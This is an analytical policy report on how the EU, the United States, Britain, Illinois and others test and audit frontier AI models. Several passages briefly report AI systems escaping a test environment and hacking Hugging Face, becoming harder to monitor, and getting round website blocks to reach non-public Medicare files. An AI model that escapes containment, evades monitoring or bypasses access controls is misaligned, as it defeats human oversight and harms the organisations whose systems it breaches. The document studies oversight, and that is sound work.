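These are upper limits. Each request must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify asking for a model's weights if it only wanted to check how often the model refuses certain questions.

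The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing. It can take them directly from the scientific panel, choose them after an open call, or hire them under the EU's normal procurement rules. It may also keep a standing list, which would avoid a new selection each time.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management or staff, and any contract with *any* provider over at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission might lose many of the most experienced people, since firms such as METR and Apollo Research have built their expertise partly by testing models with developers' cooperation. Experts must also declare their interests and have adequate information security. The developer can object to an expert, but an objection leads to dismissal only if it "manifestly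 and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria.

### What the Code of Practice asks

The Commission is meant to evaluate models only occasionally. Routine outside testing is provided for in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed it, though Meta refused to when it came out. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the act and show their compliance in some other way.

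The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For each systemic risk, the signatory runs its own evaluations and has "adequately qualified" independent external evaluators test the model.

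To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk and experience testing models. They must have suitable information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets if they need access to them. The Code does not require accreditation or approval by the AI Office, so the developer decides who meets the criteria. The developer normally also chooses and pays the evaluators.

A signatory can do without external evaluators in two situations:

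- The model is "similarly safe or safer", for the risk in question, than an existing model whose risk the developer has already found acceptable. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, and there must be no known difference between the two that could be expected to increase the risk.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

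Both exceptions apply to each risk separately. An update that makes a model better at hacking but no better at biology could still need outside testing for cyberattacks alone.

The developer must justify using an exception in the report it sends to the AI Office for each model. If it used outside evaluators, it includes any available reports from them and explains why it chose them. The AI Office can therefore see which developers use the exceptions, though the public may not be able to.

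According to the Omnibus, codes of practice have limited legal effect, and signing the Code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the act. But the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, so signing may still help a company that faces one.

### The first four months

Enforcement began soon after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers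 in the EU, had found the office very cooperative before August. He reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their paperwork ready.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* ("EU Threatens AI Providers with Model Recall"), noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

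*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies have changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In November the Commission was still asking the developers about this, although testers with access to the models could investigate it themselves.

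The AI Office has been preparing to test models. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the scientific panel, and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair. In 2025 the office invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including evaluations. It has not announced that any contractor or appointed expert has evaluated a model under Article 92. The act doesn't require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so one could be under way in secret, but nothing public suggests it.

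Four months is a short time, and it makes sense to ask for documents before a model's weights. Staffing may also be a constraint. Stan put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people, far fewer than the British institute has, even though that institute does not administer fines. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

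### Exceptions and the shortage of evaluators

Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and evaluation results, and to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

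The Code's exceptions partly support this complaint. A developer that wants to avoid outside testing decides whether its own model is similarly safe, usually based on its own benchmark results. It also decides whether an outside evaluator is qualified and how much time to offer. If an evaluator needs six weeks and the developer plans to release its model in three, the evaluator may have to decline, and the developer could then accurately report that it had failed to find anyone.

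The "similarly safe" exception is probably the less worrying of the two. It mainly helps with minor updates and smaller models, where repeating every outside test would take evaluators' time for little benefit. A developer whose new model is its best yet at hacking can't honestly use the exception for cyberattacks, because the benchmark scores would be higher. The developer could choose easy benchmarks on which both models get full marks, but the AI Office might notice that in the report.

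The exception for unavailable evaluators matters more, because it can apply to the most capable models. The argument for it is that qualified evaluators are scarce. Only some of the few hundred people in Brundage and colleagues' estimate can test for, say, biological weapons. Without the exception, developers might have to delay models for months or hire unqualified evaluators. An incompetent outside test could be worse than none, because it would make a self-assessment look independent.

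But the shortage of evaluators depends partly on how much outside testing developers will pay for and how early they ask for it. A firm duty to use outside evaluators would give them a reason to hire and train more people, whereas a generous exception lets the shortage continue. The Code's requirement to search early helps only if the AI Office rejects weak excuses. The office could, for example, ask which evaluators the developer approached, when, and on what terms. It can already demand those answers under Article 91, and doing so would take far fewer staff than testing the model itself.

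## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

Government testers in the United States and Britain usually see a model before release only because its developer has agreed to give them access. Unlike the European Commission, they cannot demand access and fine a company that refuses. The AI Security Institute does the testing in Britain. In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, took over the leading role in June 2026. By early November, the White House had not published the framework that the NSA and developers are supposed to follow.

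### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs federal agencies rather than private companies and is mostly about defending computer networks. For example, it directs agencies to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Section 3 covers AI models that are good enough at hacking to find and exploit such flaws themselves.

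Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how well models can hack. In the same period, they had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the final determination after consulting CISA and White House officials.

Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not be a covered frontier model.

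The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. The order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate, so the partners might include such organisations.

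Suppose a company trains a model that can break into well-defended corporate networks. The company approaches the government, and the NSA finds that the model is over the threshold. On 1 March the company gives the government access. On 31 March it gives the model to a bank and a power company, which use it to look for security flaws in their own systems. The public might get the model in June. The 30-day period ends when the partners get the model, so in this example the government has it for about three months before the public does. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered a week would still comply with the order.

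The order sets no pass mark and does not require developers to fix the problems testers find or to delay a release because of them. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot use section 3 to impose such a requirement, but they keep any powers they have under other laws.

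The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the agencies define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would be an attractive target for hackers.

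Developers also have reasons for caution. The order provides for protection of intellectual property and confidentiality but leaves the terms to the framework. The law firm Ropes & Gray advised companies to scrutinise those terms before opting in. It also pointed out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is over the threshold, because the criteria are secret. A developer outside the United States might face trouble in its own country if it gave its model to an American intelligence agency.

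### The unpublished framework

The administration met its 1 August deadline, and two days later an official said the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

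There is a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret. Hickok (2026) is very critical of the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. This reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, because a foreign hacker would learn little from knowing how a developer applies for a review or what makes a hospital a trusted partner.

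Later in August the White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies, generally leaving out smaller and open-source developers. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked in September for the framework to be published. The group, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the CDT, argues that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies. OpenAI could comment on a draft, but a start-up that has never seen the terms can't plan a release around them.

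On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still not public. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed it only "very partly". In early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

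It is also unclear how many models the NSA tests. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The NSA's wish for access to "all" models goes further than the order, which offers the government access only to covered frontier models. The NSA has a practical reason to want more, since it can't know whether a model is over the threshold until somebody has tested it. But if it tested every new model, the scheme would reach many developers who had no reason to think the order applied to them.

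### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark is faulty, no outside expert could notice. For example, the NSA might test models on old, well-documented software flaws, and a model could score well by remembering published solutions. The director could then designate a model that poses little threat and miss one that is much better at finding new flaws.

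The order does not say clearly who decides whether an individual model meets the threshold. It assigns several departments to develop the benchmark, then reserves "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Read strictly, that phrase refers to where the threshold lies. The Federation and Hickok both read it as also giving the director the decision on individual models, and the order names nobody else to make that decision.

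The Federation proposes a separate assessor between the developers and the deciding agencies. The Defense Department would designate some of the country's federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit organisations that work for government sponsors under long-term agreements. The candidates are:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center;
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing;
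- MIT Lincoln Laboratory;
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

All four have experience in AI and cybersecurity and already have the secure buildings that classified work requires. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense but considers both manageable.

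The proposal would probably catch more technical mistakes. It would do less to counter the influence of the NSA's own interests, because these centres work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The department is also a prospective user of the models. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. An agency that wants a powerful hacking tool for its own operations may not be the best judge of who else should have it, and a research centre that the same department pays could find it hard to point that out.

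The Federation also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, to publish criteria for trusted partners. NIST could do this without revealing anything about the benchmark, and a lot of money may depend on the criteria. Ropes & Gray expects that the choice of partners could create tiers of companies, with some getting the most capable models before their competitors. For example, one bank might spend six weeks using a new model to secure its systems while a rival waits for the public release, and the rival would want to know why it wasn't chosen.

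### CAISI and its agreements

Before the order, CAISI, a small civilian office within NIST, handled most American government testing of new models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025 (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

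The centre's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, and that some frontier developers had no such agreement.

According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These evaluations cover more than the NSA's benchmark but can't use classified material. The centre also compares American systems with those of rival states. Another of its tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is a strange task for a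 testing body, because a finding that an American model is dangerous could give a foreign regulator grounds to restrict it.

The centre can test open-weight models without the developer's agreement, because anyone can download the weights. It assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so the centre needs their help to test those models before release.

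Hickok wrote that, days after the June order, the administration asked the centre to stop issuing public reports of its assessments. The centre did list its assessment of GLM-5.2 on its website, so publication may not have stopped immediately, or the request may not have covered Chinese models. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

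The same story describes the centre as being in poor shape. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Its director left within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been running the centre as well as NIST. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, perhaps because a competent federal tester might spare it from dealing with many others.

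The White House has also been taking closer control of the centre. In about April 2026, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House and have them report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

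Critics fear that political appointees could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think the centre would gain influence, and perhaps funding, by being closer to the president. Both could be true. No evidence has emerged that the White House has altered a finding, but the centre publishes so little that outsiders would have trouble noticing if this happened.

### How the British institute runs a test

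Britain's AI Security Institute described its working methods in more detail in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before it changed its name in February 2025. Some of these practices may have changed since. At the time, the institute concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available. It used the amount of computing power used in training to roughly identify these models, and acknowledged that this could miss some risky ones.

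The institute tested models before and after release. It examined whether a model could help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, manipulate people, give them unsafe advice, or carry out long tasks without human help, and whether its safeguards would withstand attempts to bypass them. This range is wider than either American body's because it includes psychological harm.

There is usually little time for testing before a release, so the institute was piloting three tiers of testing. Worrying or surprising results in one tier lead to testing in the next.

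| Tier | What the testers do | When they do it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | Run automated tests across many subjects | To find possible concerns quickly | A few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and the report |
| 2, standard | Add manual work, such as new attacks on the safeguards and some testing by experts | When tier 1 suggests that the model is more capable than earlier ones in a worrying area | One to two weeks |
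| 3, elevated | Have experts probe the model at length, and sometimes run studies with human participants | After a big jump in capability or worrying results in tier 2 | Several weeks |

In tier 1, for example, a model might have to break into a practice computer and find hidden text called a "flag". Software can score this automatically, since the model either finds the flag or doesn't. If the model found far more flags than its predecessors, specialists would spend a week or two studying how it succeeded and trying to get it to perform better. In tier 3, the institute might compare people who do a task with the model's help against people who have only internet search. Such studies show whether the model helps in practice, but they take a lot of time and careful design.

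Given these times, the American limit of 30 days seems tight. The first two tiers could take two to four weeks if run in sequence, leaving little or no time for the third. The NSA may need less time than the British institute because it tests only for hacking and could run several kinds of test at once. But the scheme exists for models that have just surprised their testers, and a month is less useful for understanding those than for checking a model that seems ordinary.

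After a test, the institute gives the developer feedback, which the developer can use to strengthen its safeguards before release. The institute doesn't certify the model, so a developer can't fairly advertise a British test as official approval. The institute considered the science too immature to give confident assurance that a system is safe, and described its results as a snapshot of a model's capabilities and weaknesses.

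The institute publishes only some of its results. When it wrote its account, it had published results for four large language models and had run several tests before models were released. It has also released Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. Other testers can use Inspect too, but the public can't learn from it how a particular unreleased model performed.

### What the institutes cannot compel

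Because CAISI and the British institute test by agreement, neither can require a developer to provide a model or allow enough time to test it. An institute that finds a serious weakness can tell the developer and may be able to warn other parts of government, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

The British institute's access also depended on the US government. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Officials wanted to take steps to secure American systems before the models went to partners. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month.

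The request had some logic, since a new model that can find flaws in widely used software is more likely to leak if more organisations have it. But Britain is a close ally, and keeping models from its better-funded institute meant that fewer people would look for problems before release, including problems that could harm Americans.

The administration changed its mind within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers can again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The British institute may therefore have lost little testing. But the administration could make another request, and if American companies comply again, Britain has no law that lets it demand the models, a problem that more money and staff for the institute would not solve.

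### Voluntary testing or licensing in practice

The American government says developers take part by choice. The order disclaims any licensing power. In July 2026, a White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't provide approvals for AI releases (ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of CNBC's story). In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and undertake "tremendous self-policing".

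In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The best evidence is what officials have done outside the order's text. The Congressional Research Service reported in July that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. That month, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that officials were now dictating which companies could have the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves through Project Glasswing and Daybreak, programmes that gave selected organisations early access to models for cybersecurity.

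A government can also put pressure on a company without a formal penalty, by threatening to stop buying its AI services. Hickok cites a social media post in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted of having thrown Anthropic out of his department's building "forever". A developer that remembers this might hesitate to decline a request from the NSA. Ropes & Gray predicted slower pressure from customers and investors, who would begin to treat a voluntary scheme as the normal standard of care once most large companies had joined. A company that stayed out would then have to explain why.

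However, a licensing system normally applies to everyone who does the licensed activity. The smaller and open-source developers left out of the White House's preview haven't seen the conditions, so they can hardly be following them. OpenAI also complied with a request, not an order. It may have agreed with the administration that GPT-5.6 needed a cautious release, in which case its compliance shows little about what would have happened if it had refused.

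"Licensing" therefore seems a fair description of how the largest American developers now choose their early customers, if CNBC's sources are right. The evidence that public releases are also licensed is weaker, since it consists mainly of one suspension and one request. In China, a provider knows that it can't lawfully offer a public chatbot until officials accept its filing. An American developer could find out how voluntary the scheme is only by refusing a review and releasing its model anyway, and a company with large government contracts has little reason to try.

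Developers might be better off in one respect if the scheme were openly mandatory, because a licensing law would normally have published criteria and a way to appeal. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer who thought the NSA had misjudged its model could complain but couldn't rely on the order to overturn the decision. The developer might also be unable to see the test its model had failed.

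The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider whether to keep testing voluntary or require it before release. It mentions a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would make such testing compulsory for certain models. A compulsory scheme would cover companies that decline to take part voluntarily. It would also make the testers' competence more important, because a bad test could then keep a good product off the market.

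### New York's plan

New York plans to set up a state research centre to test models, Engadget reported in November 2026 ("New York will independently test AI models"). A state centre could be useful partly because it would not answer to the White House, so federal officials could not simply ask its staff to stop publishing, as they reportedly asked CAISI to do.

But the centre could not expect to use the NSA's classified benchmarks. To test models before release, it would need either the developers' agreement or a state law requiring them to provide access. The federal government might contest such a law, because an executive order of December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state regulation of AI. Without early access, the centre could still test models after release, by using ordinary accounts or downloading open weights. It would then find some problems only after the public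 had been exposed to them, but it could publish its findings without first negotiating with the developer.

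## Private audits required by law

American developers can decline a federal review of their models, but Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It is the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published safety plan and the act's main requirements, but does not have to test the model.

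### Which companies and which risks

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and that had more than $500 million in revenue, including that of their affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total operations. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered.

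The EU's threshold for systemic risk is a tenth of Illinois's, and the European Commission can also designate models below it, which Illinois officials can't do. Under Illinois law, a start-up with revenue of $400 million could train the world's most capable model without needing an auditor, though it would still have to publish some basic information about the model.

The act covers only "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Most of the 31 risks in the Chinese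 standard would fall outside this definition, as would a chatbot that gave thousands of teenagers dangerous advice about dieting.

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risks. The act lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The developer decides what to promise on each topic, and the act does not set a maximum level of risk.

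### Choosing and paying the auditor

The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results.

The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm could audit a developer that also pays it for consulting. The act also doesn't limit how many years in a row a developer can use the same firm, and an auditor that hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

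The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accountancy firm might therefore qualify by working with a few AI researchers. Illinois, unlike California, has no official register of auditors, so the developer is the first to judge who is competent.

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. It can set security rules for this access. For example, it could require the auditor to read test results in a room on the developer's premises and forbid copying or taking notes. These restrictions make leaks less likely, but they also make the auditor's work harder to check later.

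### One audit year

A hypothetical developer with revenue of $2 billion a year publishes its framework on 1 January 2028. The developer promises to test every new frontier model for expert-level help with biological weapons. If a model scores above a certain level, the head of safety must approve its safeguards before release. The framework also limits access to the weights of unreleased models to 40 named employees.

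The developer hires an auditor in February. The auditor confirms that the framework covers all ten topics and reads the passages redacted from the public version. In May the developer releases a new model with the transparency report that the act requires. The report summarises the developer's risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. The auditor asks for the full assessments and finds that the summary is accurate.

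The auditor then compares dates and finds that the model exceeded the biology score on 20 April and went on sale on 10 May, but the head of safety didn't approve the safeguards until 24 May. The developer explains that the safeguards were working all along and the head of safety was on leave. The auditor also checks the access records for the weights and finds 55 names instead of 40.

The act requires a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real power to carry out the framework. The auditor might interview the head of safety and ask whether anyone could have stopped the May release. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers prepare for such questions with steps such as having the board oversee catastrophic risks and writing down who must be told about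 an incident. The auditor also checks that the developer has reviewed its framework during the year and has sent the state summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from its internal use of models.

In November the auditor delivers its report. The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe the lapses and the developer's reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain the methods and information they used. The lead auditor signs it. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a slower auditor might not have reported until well into 2029.

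The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the full report until five years after it withdraws its last frontier model from use.

Breaking its own framework violates the act, so the developer could face a penalty for the lapses. Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the same limits apply to a developer that skips the audit. For this developer, $1 million is 0.05 per cent of annual revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3 per cent would be $60 million. The publicity might worry the developer more than the penalty. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that an audit report could direct regulators to a company's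 failings and become evidence in a lawsuit.

The auditor has not needed to query the model at any point in the year. The act gives the auditor a right to "materials" but does not mention access to the model. If the developer's biology test was poor, the auditor could confirm that the developer ran it on time without establishing whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

The act limits the audit to section 10, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports and the audit itself. Some law firms, including Skadden in Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, incorrectly describe it as covering the whole act. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would look at how the developer handles incidents, because that is one of the framework's ten topics, but doesn't have to check that every report reached the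 state within the 72 hours allowed.

### Auditing without agreed standards

The bill passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, MeriTalk SLG reported. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. The technology industry groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. The groups argued that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established auditing methods or agreed safety standards, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

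The act tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have detailed rules for auditing company accounts, but nobody has yet written an equivalent for frontier AI. One auditor might treat a late approval as a material deviation and another as a clerical slip, and the act would not settle the matter.

Qualified auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence that the act requires. It suggests that firms already doing cybersecurity audits might learn what else they need to know by 2028.

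The NYU center, which supports the law, replies that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the requirement will encourage more people to become AI auditors and develop auditing methods. This is plausible, and so is a similar effect on outside evaluators in the EU. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers hold a trial audit before the first compulsory one, which would also give auditors some practice. The center would like the state's emergency management agency to publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

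The center also argues that the audit's task is modest, since an auditor can establish whether a company kept its promises without settling how to measure a model's safety. This is a good answer to the objection that the audits are impossible, but it means that passing an audit is weak evidence that the model is safe.

A company can also make the audit easier by promising less. The center quotes a typical commitment from an existing framework, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a developer can hardly break. If the imagined developer had written that its head of safety "may" review safeguards before release, the auditor would have had much less to report. Companies have a further reason to choose such wording because they can be penalized for breaking their frameworks. The center therefore wants other states to set standards for what an adequate framework contains.

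Legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential, may also complicate audits. Cooley advises developers to review its role in their audits. The act does not mention privilege. If a company discussed its safety problems mainly through its lawyers, the company and the auditor might disagree about which documents the auditor could read.

### What the state can read

DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly entitles any Illinois agency to an unredacted audit report. The attorney general and the emergency management agency can ask for the report, but the developer can give them a redacted copy. The redactions must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must also describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect.

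The act exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests. Legislators evidently expected officials to sometimes have one, perhaps because a developer volunteered it or the attorney general obtained it in a lawsuit.

There are good reasons to keep parts of a report from the public. A list of weaknesses in the protection of a model's weights would be useful to thieves, who might also steal the list from a state office. But officials could read the full report on the developer's premises, as auditors can, without keeping a copy. Under the present wording, if a developer hid an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret, the attorney general might have to go to court to find out. An employee responsible for catastrophic risks could also alert the state, and the act protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation.

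### New York and California

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework and to report on new models and serious incidents, as the Illinois act does, but neither requires an audit.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits a year later |
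| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Normal time limit for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A developer in California or New York must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but Latham & Watkins treats this as a policy the company sets for itself. In California, the imagined developer would have published much the same documents. No outsider would have routinely compared the approval date with the release date, so the public would probably have learned about the lapse only if an employee reported it or the attorney general investigated.

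California's AI policy working group recommended audits in its final report, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors and send yearly reports to the state's attorney general.

It is unclear exactly when New York dropped the audit clause. MultiState mentions it only in the bill as introduced, while the NYU center writes that the state "initially passed" it and then removed it after months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

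The bill shrank in other ways too. In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed what City & State (2025) called a complete rewrite. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that the new version omitted a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm. Legislative leaders won some concessions before Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, but they agreed to amend it the following year to largely match California's law.

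Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists had put a lot of pressure on the negotiators. He also suggested that advertisements had exaggerated the harm the act would do. Gounardes is not neutral, but the NYU center also describes heavy lobbying. In Illinois, support from two of the companies that would have to pay for audits may have made the other companies' objections less persuasive.

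### Australia's proposal

Australia plans to require companies developing the most advanced models to allow independent evaluation of them, which could involve testing the models themselves. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the plan on 10 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The companies would also have to maintain security controls, manage major risks, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to changing standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties.

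The announcement followed an incident in June. While researching public spending on medicines, an OpenAI model got around website blocks and reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Albanese said the model obtained no personal details. OpenAI told the government three months later by emailing a general public inbox (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*).

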